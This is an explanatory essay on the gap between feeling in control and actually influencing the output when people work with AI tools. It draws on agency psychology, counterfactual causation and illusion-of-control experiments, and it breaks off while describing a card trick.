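# Feeling in control without being in control when working with AI

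## Feeling in control and being in control

Felt control is a person's experience or belief that their actions determine an outcome. People who write, program or plan with an AI tool usually have some felt control, and this differs from the effect their actions have on the tool's output. The two often go together, but people can also feel more or less in control than they are.

Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for an essay on whether her town should close its high street to cars. She cuts two sentences from the draft, changes an adjective, moves a paragraph up and sends the essay off. She would say that she was in charge throughout. But her request made almost no difference to the argument if a longer request, a vaguer one, or one without the points she cared about most would have produced much the same argument in much the same order, and she would have trimmed it only a little each time.

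The writer is fictional, but real people reason the same way. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of people who wrote with AI co-writing systems, one participant felt "obviously still in control of the piece, because I actually deleted a few sentences". Users of a writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) felt in control because they could write their own text, nothing nudged them, and the suggestions were relevant to what they had typed. Some of these reasons are decent evidence of real influence, since a person who types half the sentences directly changes the text. Deleting a few sentences is much weaker evidence, because it leaves the rest of the piece unchanged.

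### The feeling and the judgement

Psychologists mostly call felt control the "sense of agency", which *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) defines as the experience of controlling one's body and the external environment. It has two levels. The feeling of agency is the immediate sense of causing something, before any reflection. When a typist presses a key and the letter appears, she doesn't have to work out who put it there. The judgement of agency is the considered answer a person gives when asked whether they caused or controlled something. According to *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013), the judgement draws on the feeling and also on context and background beliefs, so a person can arrive at it by inference (the next section covers how). The writer's claim to have been in charge is a judgement, as is every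 answer on a questionnaire about an AI tool.

The two levels, feeling and judgement, can differ. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, had people play a small online game. The player pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved that way and won or lost ten points. In one condition, the player pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated the direction. In the other, the player pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. To measure the feeling indirectly, the researchers had players estimate short time intervals, because people tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together than they were. To measure the judgement, they asked players to what extent they had caused the ghost to move, on a scale from 0 to 4.

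Players fully controlled the ghost's direction with the arrow keys and, on reflection, mostly judged that they had caused its movement, but their time estimates suggest that they didn't feel in control of it. They perceived the gap between their key press and the voice as shorter than it was, but not the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement. Their estimates also showed no stronger sense of control with the arrow keys than with the spacebar.

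The shortening of perceived time is open to dispute as a measure of agency. Synofzik and colleagues warned in 2013 that it may reflect any perceived causal link rather than agency in particular. Another problem is that the players estimated the gap between the computer's voice and the movement, not between their own key press and the movement. The task also involved a ghost moving left or right, which is quite different from commissioning an essay, and Didion and colleagues are cautious about applying the result to weightier tasks.

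### Influence over what, compared with what

The spacebar players mostly judged that they had not caused the ghost's movement, even though it moved because they pressed the bar. They could not choose the direction, and they seem to have answered as if the question were about that.

Actual influence is how much a specified feature of the outcome would have differed if the person had acted differently. A claim about influence is meaningful only if it specifies both the feature and the alternative action. Pressing the spacebar, rather than pressing nothing, had complete influence over whether the ghost moved but none over its direction.

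The underlying idea is old in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces its modern form to David Lewis, who in 1973 described a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it. Later philosophers argued that causal claims involve unstated comparisons with alternatives. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake made her ill if the alternative was leaving without it, but not if the alternative was paying for it, since she would still have eaten it.

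Whether the writer controlled the essay likewise depends on what her request is compared with. The essay would not exist if she had sent no request, but wording the request differently would have barely changed its argument. People who feel in control rarely specify which comparison they mean.

How much influence a user had over a text depends on how different the alternative requests are allowed to be. If she had asked for a sonnet about whales, the text would certainly have changed. Lewis's later theory, which defines influence by how changes in one event would change another, has the same problem. It counts only "not-too-distant" alterations, so it needs some measure of distance. For AI tools, the sensible range is probably the requests this person might really have made for this task. Choosing that range is a judgement call, and anyone who claims that a user had little influence ought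 to say what range they used.

### Four combinations

A person may or may not feel in control, and may or may not have influence, so there are four cases. Each case has the feature of the outcome in brackets.

| | The person has influence | The person has little or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels in control** | A user asks for the answer in French, gets French, and knows why (language) | The writer and her essay (line of argument) |
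| **Does not feel in control** | A user mentions a deadline in passing, and the tool deals with that request before the others; the user puts it down to chance (order of work) | A mail program summarises the inbox overnight, and the user reads the summary as it comes (what the summary includes) |

The top right cell is the one that worries people, and laboratory experiments have found evidence for it even without AI. In the experiments of *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people often reported agency over events they had not influenced, typically when the events matched their actions by chance. Machines that help can have a similar effect. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a game in which players moved a dot under a delay that made the task very hard. Players felt more agency when the computer ignored their wrong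 commands than when it carried out every command.

This doesn't always happen, though. The same review describes a flight simulator study in which people's sense of having caused a manoeuvre weakened as the autopilot did more of it.

The bottom left cell gets less attention than it should. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) tested five language models on competing instructions, with a short framing phrase, eight words long on average, in front of one of them. The models followed the framed instruction 43% to 233% more often than when nonsense text took the phrase's place. The experiment didn't test what users notice. But people put phrases like these into requests out of habit, and they may be steering the tool quite strongly with words they wouldn't think to mention if asked how they steered it.

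### Putting a number on it

Where a person either acts or doesn't, and an outcome either happens or doesn't, a single number expresses average influence. It is the contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

ΔP is the probability of the outcome when the person acts minus its probability when they do not. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* computes ΔP from four counts and credits the measure to Allan. A positive ΔP means the outcome is more likely with the action, a negative ΔP means it is less likely, and zero means the action makes no difference to how often the outcome occurs.

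In a hypothetical example, a user gives an AI tool long, detailed instructions, and someone compares the results with those for the same tasks without the instructions.

| | Acceptable result | Unacceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 90 | 10 |
| No detailed instructions | 88 | 12 |

ΔP is 90/100 − 88/100, or 0.02. A user who always writes detailed instructions sees only the top row, where nine results in ten are good, and this looks a lot like control. Because she never leaves out the detail, she doesn't see that the results would be good almost as often without it.

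With only a hundred tries in each row, a gap of two could easily be luck, so the ΔP of 0.02 assumes that the rates are the tool's true long-run rates. ΔP is also a net figure. A small ΔP shows that a person hardly moves the success rate, not that they changed nothing in any particular case. The instructions might rescue two results in every hundred and spoil none, or they might rescue all twelve failures and spoil ten results that would have been fine. Both give 90 successes in a hundred and a ΔP of 0.02, but in the second case the instructions determine whether 22 results in a hundred succeed or fail.

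Having little influence over whether the work is acceptable doesn't show that a user lacks influence over its other features. Suppose the same user always asks for a formal tone, and that results are formal 95 times in 100 but would be formal only 15 times in 100 if she didn't ask. Her ΔP for tone is 0.80. The same set of instructions then gives her almost no influence over whether the work is acceptable and a great deal over how it sounds. I would guess that this pattern is common in practice, but the point requires only that it be possible.

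*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) kept the input examples fixed, varied only the prompt, and looked separately at changes in the model's judgements, the evidence it prioritised and how it organised the task. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) tested the effect of people's own instructions. Participants revised a default prompt, and the researchers then ran both versions on 20 questions set aside for the test. In the baseline condition, an average of 3.25 of the 20 outputs changed. With an interface that helped people build up test cases as they went, the average was 4.25, but the difference was not statistically significant. For four people in the baseline condition, none of the outputs changed. Comparing outputs cannot show whether those four felt in control.

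Comparisons like this are rare outside software. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* argues that experimenters can diagnose felt control as illusory only if they know how much control a person actually has and can adjust it, which is almost never possible in everyday life. AI tools are a partial exception, because users can often resend a request to the same model with a phrase removed.

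### What control is not

Several neighbouring ideas get mixed up with control, and an answer about one of them is not an answer about another.

Contribution is what a person supplied to the work, such as words or ideas. Someone can supply half the words of a text without changing its argument, or change the whole argument with one short instruction, and how to count such contributions is disputed. People may also not know how much they contributed. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) notes that users may have trouble tracking what came from whom when AI output blends into a draft.

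Ownership is the sense that the work is one's own. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* linked it to pride in the text and to whether the text sounded like them. Several thought a writer could keep ownership while taking help from other people or an AI, depending partly on how much help the writer used.

Responsibility means having to answer for the result, and it depends on people's roles as well as their influence. If a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers, the flowers' death depends equally on both failures, yet people blame the gardener. An editor who approves an AI-written article without changing it is still responsible for it.

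The power to reject is a person's ongoing ability to refuse, delete or edit what the AI proposes. It gives them a say in whether a given text goes out, but not, by itself, in what the AI proposes.

### When the tool would have done it anyway

Defining influence by what would have happened otherwise has a well-known weakness. If a user types a word that autocomplete would have supplied had she paused, the word would have appeared either way. By the definition above, she had no influence over it, even though her typing was the only thing that put it there.

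Philosophers file such cases under overdetermination, where more than one thing was enough for the outcome. The stricter name for this one is preemption, since her typing cut the autocomplete off before it did anything. A small model makes the structure plain. Let T be 1 if she types the word, A be 1 if autocomplete supplies it, and W be 1 if the word appears. Then:

A = 1 − T

W = 1 if either T or A is 1, and 0 otherwise

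Here T = 1, so A = 0 and W = 1. If T were 0, A would be 1 and W would still be 1, so the word's appearance does not depend on her. One repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to several theorists including Judea Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock, is to hold A at its actual value of 0 while changing T. W then drops to 0, so her typing counts as a cause. This is a good way to identify what caused the word but a poor way to judge how much difference she made, because holding A at 0 means supposing that the autocomplete sits idle when she pauses, when in fact it would have supplied the word.

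It helps more to compare what she did with a different alternative. She had no influence compared with typing nothing, but if she had typed a different word, that word would have appeared, so by that comparison she had plenty. That seems to me the right description of ordinary autocomplete, and it needs no new theory of causation.

A person can produce an outcome without having influence over it. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* includes an example from Steve Yablo. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy has thrown a "Smart Rock" with sensors and an engine, programmed to make sure that the bottle shatters in exactly that way at exactly that moment. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the Smart Rock never steps in, but it would have if her throw had been off in the slightest. Suzy broke the bottle, even though no change to her throw would have changed the shattering. The writing equivalent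 is an editor program that replaces any other wording with the house phrase. A user who types the house phrase unprompted wrote it, but she has no influence over the wording because the program would have changed any alternative to the same phrase.

Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations: dependence, where the second event would not have happened without the first, and production, where the first event helps to bring about the second. He is more confident in the distinction than in his own analysis of production, and philosophers have not settled the matter. Hitchcock (2007) found none of the many attempts to deal with preemption and overdetermination entirely satisfactory. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, also takes overdetermination as evidence of two concepts of cause, but distinguishes one that ignores what is relevant to us from one that takes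 it into account.

Actual influence, as defined here, is dependence only, so a user can produce every letter of a feature and still have had no influence over it. She can also influence a feature without producing it. In Hall's example, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would otherwise have stopped a bomber hundreds of miles away. The bombing depends on him, though he has no physical connection with it. Similarly, when an AI tool drafts a paragraph and then offers a rewrite, and the user clicks "reject", the original paragraph is in the final text because of her click, though she wrote none of it. Counting typed words would give her no credit and the user of the house phrase full credit, while measuring dependence would do the opposite.

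## How people judge that they caused something

People rarely find out what would have happened if they had acted differently. A user who says she steered an AI tool is relying on what she can notice: what she meant to happen, what did happen, whether anything else could have caused it, and how well it turned out. Psychologists have three main accounts of how cues like these lead to a sense of having caused something. They developed these accounts by studying button presses and hand movements, long before chatbots could write essays, but *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, a recent review, still presents the same three.

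### Comparing the result with a prediction

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, describe it roughly like this:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles.
2. From the same command, it predicts what the person will see and feel.
3. It compares the prediction with what the person then sees and feels.
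4. If the two match, she feels that she caused the event. If they don't, the feeling weakens or disappears.

This explains why delay does so much damage to the sense of control. When a mouse pointer trails behind the hand, its movement doesn't match the prediction. Researchers have also used the model to explain delusions of control in schizophrenia, in which people feel that some outside force is moving their body.

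The model works best when people can predict the result of an action exactly, as with a key press or a reach, and explains less when they have only a rough idea of what the result will be.

### Having the thought first

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people infer whether they caused an event by comparing their thoughts with what they see happen. In his theory of apparent mental causation, a person feels that she caused an event when the thought of it came just before it (priority), the thought fits the event (consistency), and she sees no other likely cause (exclusivity). All three conditions can hold even if the thought did not cause the event.

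*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes an early test by Wegner and Wheatley in which a participant and a confederate of the experimenters both rested their hands on a wooden square mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a screen full of objects, while the participant heard the names of some of the objects through headphones. Participants then rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). Hearing an object's name beforehand was enough to make people feel that they had intended to stop on it when their partner had forced the stop. People who had stopped the cursor freely weren't very sure that they had intended to, and gave an average rating of only 56.

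In a later experiment, the participant did not move at all. In *Vicarious Agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) had a student stand in front of a full-length mirror with her arms hidden under a smock. A helper stood behind her, out of sight, and reached forward through the sleeves, so the mirror showed the helper's hands in place of her own. For three and a half minutes, the helper followed 26 recorded instructions, such as waving hello with the right hand. Sixteen participants heard the instructions too, and 17 heard nothing.

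On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who heard the instructions before the movements rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on average, compared with 2.05 for the others. The effect was modest, as even the higher average was below the middle of the scale. The arms also didn't look or feel significantly more like the participants' own. The effect disappeared when the instructions came after the movements, as the priority condition requires. Participants who heard the instructions beforehand also had a stronger skin response when a rubber band snapped against the helper's wrist, which is hard to explain as an attempt to tell the experimenters what they wanted to hear. According to *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action*, many studies have since found similar effects with other actions and outcomes.

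### Weighing the cues

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* recounts that psychologists traditionally assumed these two accounts excluded each other. Moore and Fletcher discuss a study of seven patients undergoing brain surgery that is a problem for both. When surgeons stimulated a region at the back of the brain strongly enough, the patients said they had moved, although nobody could detect any movement. Neither account easily explains this, because the patients had no movement to compare with a prediction and no visible event for a thought to fit.

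Moore and Fletcher propose that people combine whatever cues they have, and that the less reliable a cue is, the less it counts. They take the rule from research on perception. When people judge an object's size by sight and touch together, they go mostly by sight, but they lean more on touch once experimenters make the view less clear. For two cues, the rule is:

estimate = w₁ × cue₁ + w₂ × cue₂

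w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here σ² is the variance of a cue, or how noisy it is, and the two weights add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is steering an object on a screen. How closely the object follows her hand suggests that her control is 3 out of 10, while her success at the task suggests 8. If the variance is 1 for the first cue and 4 for the second, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and her combined estimate is 4.0. Suppose a delay then makes it hard to tell which movement produced which response, raising the variance of the first cue to 16. The weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and her estimate rises to 7.0. The two cues still suggest 3 and 8, but she feels much more in control because the cue suggesting low control has become less reliable.

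The full theory also includes prior beliefs, so a person who starts out confident that she is in charge needs stronger evidence to change her mind. Moore and Fletcher admitted in 2012 that the support for their account was indirect. In one supporting experiment, hints about the outcome affected people's sense of agency more when someone else controlled their movement than when they moved voluntarily.

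### Steering a dot with hidden help

The dot game that Pagliari and colleagues describe put the cues in conflict. Wen, Yamashita and Asama ran the original experiment, reported in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015). They asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible with left and right keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away from the target.

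The students knew that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape their control, but they didn't know that the computer was helping. After each trial they rated how much control they had had over the dot, from 1 to 9.

| Delay | Share of commands ignored in assisted trials | Control rating with help, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Higher |
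| 700 ms | 50.4% | Higher |

Overall, the students gave higher control ratings with help than without it (F(1,16) = 8.92, p < .01; a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time if help had no effect). Only one of them noticed that the dot didn't respond to many commands on its way to the target. Even at 100 milliseconds, where nearly a third of the commands did nothing, the ratings didn't drop.

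The students' ratings of control rose where their performance improved. Help made them faster at the longer delays but not at 100 milliseconds. In a statistical model, assistance was linked to the ratings only through performance, while delay was also linked to them directly. Students performed at least about as well with help at 400 milliseconds as without it at 100 milliseconds, but they still felt less in control.

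The experiment was small, and Wen and colleagues can't establish from the statistical model that doing better caused the higher ratings, because performance and ratings were both outcomes. They also didn't ask the students why they felt more in control.

They put the loss of actual control at about 42%, the average share of commands that the computer ignored. That is a fair measure of control over the dot's direction, but a student who cared only about reaching the square could say that the dot did what she wanted more often with help. Her skill mattered less, though, because once the dot was roughly on course, the computer let through only turns towards the target. Even careless key presses would then have tended to bring it to the square.

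### "It went well, so I was in control"

Wen and colleagues call the reasoning behind such ratings "goal-directed inference". People assume that they would succeed if they were in control, so when they succeed, they conclude that they were in control. This is reasonable, since people who control things tend to get better results. But hidden help makes success likely whether or not the person is in control, so a good result is as little evidence of control as it was for the user who always wrote detailed instructions.

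Knowing about the help doesn't necessarily stop people from reasoning like this. In a computer game that Metcalfe and Greene devised for a 2007 study, players moved a box with a mouse to catch Xs and avoid Os. In the "magic" condition, the game counted a hit when the box merely came near an X. Wen and colleagues report that players' judgements of control still followed their performance, even when the players knew that the improvement was largely due to something else. Better performance went along with a steadier mouse, however, so the study couldn't show which of the two mattered more.

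A later experiment, which Pagliari and colleagues review, resembled the dot game, except that the experimenters told participants about the assistance beforehand. Participants felt more in control when the assistance improved their performance, even when the experimenters told them that it had caused the improvement.

Adults can discount outside help that they detect, but they may not discount it enough. In *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan* (2010), a follow-up to the Xs and Os game, children aged eight to ten took full credit for the magic and showed no sign of realising that anything else was behind it. College students and older adults did respond to the manipulation, the students more than the older adults.

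### Taking the blame for a computer's typos

Skilled typing is closer to what people do with AI tools, and typists make a similar mistake about text. In Logan and Crump's *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), a program secretly changed what appeared on the screen. In one experiment, 22 good typists copied 600 words, one at a time (Discover, *If You Correct Typists' Mistakes While They Type, Do They Notice?*). The program put errors into about 6% of words and corrected about 45% of the typists' real errors (Science News, *The fingers don't lie*).

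The typists mostly took credit for the program's corrections. They also took the blame for errors the program inserted, which suggests that vanity wasn't the main reason. They assumed they had typed whatever was on the screen, which is a safe assumption in ordinary typing because nobody else is at the keyboard.

The typists did register the difference at some level. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* explains that people usually slow down briefly after a typing mistake, and that these typists did so after their real errors but not after the inserted ones. In terms of the comparator model, their hand movements gave them accurate information about who had made each error, but when asked, they based their answers on what they saw on the screen.

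Logan and Crump also asked the typists directly whether the computer might have corrected some words. National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* reports that only around 20% then said they had noticed nothing unusual. So most of the typists could suspect the computer once someone had named it as a possible cause, though some may just have been agreeing with the question.

### When automation lowers felt control

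The flight simulator study mentioned earlier points the other way. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people supervise a simulated aircraft and steer it around other planes. The experiment had four levels of automation:

- The person chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
- The computer chose the heading, and the person set and engaged it.
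- The computer chose and set the heading, and the person only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything, and the person watched.

After each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with every step up in automation (F(3,36) = 46.2, p < .01), which was accurate because participants were doing less. An indirect measure based on their perception of time also fell with every step.

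A 2021 study of automation levels is sometimes taken as further evidence of a decline, but its results are more complicated. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had people use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target. Without telling them, the computer reduced their tracking error by a fixed percentage. If *a* is the level of automation, written as a fraction, this amounts to:

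cursor position = (1 − a) × position set by the joystick + a × position of the target

Moving the joystick therefore shifted the cursor (1 − a) times as far as under manual control. At 90% automation, people had a tenth of their usual influence over where the cursor went.

The study consisted of two experiments with 30 people each. People felt more in control at 33% automation than under manual control. Their sense of control wasn't significantly different from the manual level at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and was lower only at 95% and under full automation. They rated their own performance higher than under manual control at all of these settings, including full automation, when the joystick did nothing.

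Ueda and colleagues conclude that automation raised the sense of agency until it passed 90%. This slightly overstates the result, because ratings rose significantly only at 33%, and the lack of a significant difference at 90% doesn't prove that people felt equally in control. Still, it is striking that ratings didn't clearly drop when people lost so much influence. The researchers suggest that at 95% the gap between hand and cursor became so obvious that people gave it more weight than their good performance. This explanation fits cue integration, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

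### What seems to decide the direction

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) points out that automation can take control away from people while improving their performance. Losing control weakens people's feeling of control, while performing better strengthens it. Three conditions seem to influence which effect is stronger.

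Felt control seems to rise only when results improve. In the dot game, it rose only at the delays where help made people faster. When Ueda and colleagues had the computer increase the tracking error by 66% instead of reducing it, felt control fell.

Continuous activity also seems to help people feel agency. The dot and joystick players were steering the whole time, and the cursor vanished if a joystick player stopped moving for more than a second. By contrast, Berberian's participants gave separate commands or none. But activity isn't enough by itself. Pagliari and colleagues cite a driving simulator study in which people felt less agency with assistance than when driving manually.

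The other condition is how visible the help is. Participants in the flight simulator could see which steps the computer had taken over, but those in the dot game couldn't tell which commands it had dropped. A general warning that a machine is helping has much less effect than seeing it take over a particular step. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) illustrates this. Participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle near a goal, knowing that the system would often stop the circle whatever they did. The system did so in 86% of trials.

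In those automatic trials, people still rated their part in stopping the circle at almost 6 out of 10, compared with nearly 7 when they had stopped it themselves. If the circle flashed as they pressed the key, the rating rose from 5.82 to 6.08, although the flash had nothing to do with the braking. Flashes at random moments lowered the rating. The effect is small, but it shows that a response to people's actions can increase how much control they feel over something those actions didn't affect.

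None of these experiments varied all three conditions independently, so we don't yet know how much each one matters. What the machine helps with may matter too. In another study that Pagliari and colleagues cite, operators' sense of agency stayed high when a semi-automatic system helped them along the path, but was much weaker when the system took them to the goal.

### Which conditions AI tools meet

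The experiments above did not involve AI writing or coding tools, so applying their findings to these tools is an inference. Three common ways of working with them meet the conditions to different degrees.

| | Is the person continuously active? | Is the machine's part hard to see? | Do the results improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autocomplete during typing** | Yes | Partly: a suggestion stands out until the user accepts it, then looks like the rest of the text | Often |
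| **A chatbot drafts and the user edits** | Only while editing | Not at first, but more so as edits and draft blend | Often |
| **A coding agent works unattended** | No | No | Often |

By this reasoning, autocomplete should most easily increase users' feeling of control, because it most resembles the dot game. A coding agent left to work alone is more like the flight simulator at its highest setting, so its user should feel less in control. Chatbots fall in between, and how much control their users feel may depend on how much they edit.

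A user's request comes before the chatbot's text and usually fits it, so Wegner's conditions of priority and consistency hold, but exclusivity doesn't, because the chatbot obviously wrote the text. The people at the mirror also knew that the hands weren't theirs, yet hearing the instructions still raised their ratings a little. A coding agent that shows its plan before carrying it out gives its user a similar preview. In one study cited by Pagliari and colleagues, messages about what an automated system was about to do made the people supervising it feel more in control. Seeing the plan gives users influence if they can change it, but those who only read it may just feel more in control.

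Another reason people might still feel in control when an AI writes for them comes from the comparator model. A typist knows exactly which letter should appear when she presses a key, but someone who asks for an essay has only a loose expectation, which many different essays would meet. If cue integration works for text as it seems to for movement, people should give little weight to whether the essay matches that expectation and much more to how good it is. The writer with the high street essay would then feel in control of almost any competent essay on the subject.

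## The illusion of control

The illusion of control is the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one really does. The psychologist Ellen Langer named it in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), where she defined it as expecting a higher probability of success than the facts justify. The writer with the high street essay is under this illusion if she thinks her request shaped the argument more than it did.

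That definition is too broad because it leaves out what the person does. Someone who is sure she will win the lottery fits it even if she doesn't care who picks her ticket. Suppose every ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and four people can either pick a ticket or let a clerk pick one. The last column shows each person's believed ΔP, which is the chance of winning she thinks she has with her own pick minus the chance she thinks she has with the clerk's.

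| | Her estimate if she picks | Her estimate if the clerk picks | Believed ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is accurate** | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| **Is optimistic** | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| **Enjoys choosing** | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| **Has an illusion of control** | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |

A lottery player who greatly overestimates her chances can still be right that picking the ticket herself doesn't affect them. Another player might pay extra to pick her own ticket because she enjoys choosing, without being wrong about anything.

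Overconfidence in a skill is harder to separate from the illusion of control. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, don't count a poker player's inflated view of his skill as strictly illusory, because his decisions do affect who wins. They contrast poker with slot machines that have a "stopper" button for braking the reels. The machine settles the result when the reels start to spin, so there is no skill to be overconfident about. But the definition above covers exaggerated as well as imaginary influence, so the poker player meets it if he overestimates how much his decisions change his chances. People who use AI tools are usually more like the poker player than the slot machine player, since their requests have some effect.

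### Lottery tickets and skill cues

Langer thought that people treat a game of chance like a game of skill when it has features of one. She named four such features, or skill cues: competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. Relying on these cues is sensible in real games of skill, since a tennis player has a better chance against a nervous opponent or with a racket she knows well. In Langer's first study, people cut cards against either a confident or a nervous competitor, although nerves can't change which card comes up.

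In her best-known study, as Clark and Wohl recount, she offered office workers a $1 lottery ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Of the 53 who took part, 27 chose their ticket, and the other 26 each received a ticket matched to one that a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, she asked them what they would sell their ticket for. The choosers wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

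Another study tested involvement by having some people learn their three lottery numbers over successive days and others learn all three at once. Langer then offered to swap their ticket for one in a lottery with an obviously better chance of winning. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The gradual group was also more confident of winning with the original ticket. These results are better evidence of an illusion than the selling prices are, because someone who knows the odds could still ask a high price simply because she likes her ticket.

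### Seventeen experiments on choice

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) make this objection to the ticket study in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*. The choosers may have picked a player they liked, or dreaded selling a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win. Either would raise the price they asked, even if they judged the odds correctly.

The three researchers say they fully expected to find the effect. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in all, and registered their plans in advance. In the first nine, some participants chose among options with the same prospects, such as the numbers on a die or identical-looking chocolates, and the rest were given one at random. Choosing made no significant difference to how confident people were, how much they bet or how much they expected to like the chocolate. In the first experiment, choosers rated their likelihood of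 winning 5.49 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the others rated theirs 5.45.

To check whether the questions were too blunt to pick up a difference, the researchers let some people choose among six numbers whose chances of winning ranged from 10% to 60%. These people bet $0.25 of their $0.50 on average, while people who received one of the six at random bet $0.20. When all the numbers had the same chance, both groups bet $0.18. The bets therefore responded to choice when choosing could improve the odds.

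An effect finally appeared when participants estimated probabilities. In four experiments, they either chose a box or were given one from a set of identical boxes, one of which would win a bonus. The largest effect came from an experiment with three boxes, where people who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance of winning on average, and people who were given one said 32.1%. But in each experiment, at least three-quarters of participants gave exactly the right probability, so a minority produced the difference.

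Klusowski and colleagues argue that this minority already believed that some boxes were luckier than others. In a made-up example, 70 out of 100 people give each of three boxes a one-in-three chance, and the other 30 give a favourite box 50% and the remaining two 25% each. If everyone chooses, the 30 take their favourites, and the average estimate for the chosen box is 0.7 × 33.3% + 0.3 × 50%, or 38.3%. If a computer hands out the boxes, the 30 get their favourites a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%. Choosers are then five percentage points more confident on average, even though choosing did not change anyone's estimate for any box.

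The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. A sizeable minority already gave the boxes unequal chances, despite clear instructions that the chances were equal. If choosing created the illusion, people who had chosen should have given their top-rated box a higher chance than people who had not yet chosen. The top-rated box averaged 39.9% before choosing and 38.4% after in one experiment, and 38.0% and 37.3% in the other. One weakness is that choosers in these two experiments were not significantly more confident in their own box than non-choosers, so there was little effect to explain.

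*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people and got the same result. Among people who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave uneven estimates, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one at random and 20.7% of those who did not have one yet. For the first two groups, the data were 50 times more likely if choosing had no effect than if it had one. Superstition did predict uneven estimates, which were more common among people who agreed with statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny."

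### What is left of the older claim

These results are strong evidence against the idea that choosing alone creates an illusion of control. People may still have the illusion for other reasons. Someone who takes the middle box because she thinks it is luckier believes that being able to choose improved her chances. She is wrong about her influence, even though she held her mistaken belief about the box before she chose.

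Clark and Wohl defend Langer along these lines, arguing that choice is one of many factors that can amplify a belief that there is more to the game than chance. They point out that people choose their relatives' birthdays as lottery numbers because they already think those numbers are special. But the 17 experiments showed no sign that choosing amplifies such beliefs either.

Langer's other cues could still produce an illusion of control, because Klusowski and colleagues didn't test competition, familiarity or involvement. Their participants made one quick choice for a small prize, whereas someone using an AI tool may spend an hour on a request. Results on other simple tasks are mixed, though. According to Clark and Wohl, Robert Ladouceur's team struggled to reproduce Langer's effects on confidence and betting in experiments with coin tosses and dice.

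### Frequent success

Frequent success is a more promising explanation of the illusion of control than choice. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students press a button, or leave it alone, and judge how much control they had over a light. Even when pressing made no difference (ΔP = 0), students who weren't depressed thought they had more control if the light came on often.

The players in the dot game also took success as a sign of control, but the game never showed them what would have happened without their key presses. Alloy and Abramson's students could see how often the light came on when they did nothing, and they were still misled. Clark and Wohl note that frequent action also strengthens the illusion and that instructions to think analytically weaken it. A user who always writes detailed instructions is like someone who presses the button nearly every time.

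Alloy and Abramson are better known for another finding, that depressed students judged their control more accurately. *Sadder but Wiser?* (Bownds, 2022) describes a failed attempt by Dev and colleagues to replicate it. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* reports the objection that Dev's team repeated only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the least robust findings. The dispute is about whether depressed people escape the illusion, but it matters more here that frequent success can produce it in others.

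### A card trick

Magicians can make people think that their action decided an outcome when it had no effect on it. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, studied a trick called the criss-cross force:

1. The magician puts a card of her choice on top of the deck.
2. The spectator lifts off as many cards as he likes and puts them down next to the rest.
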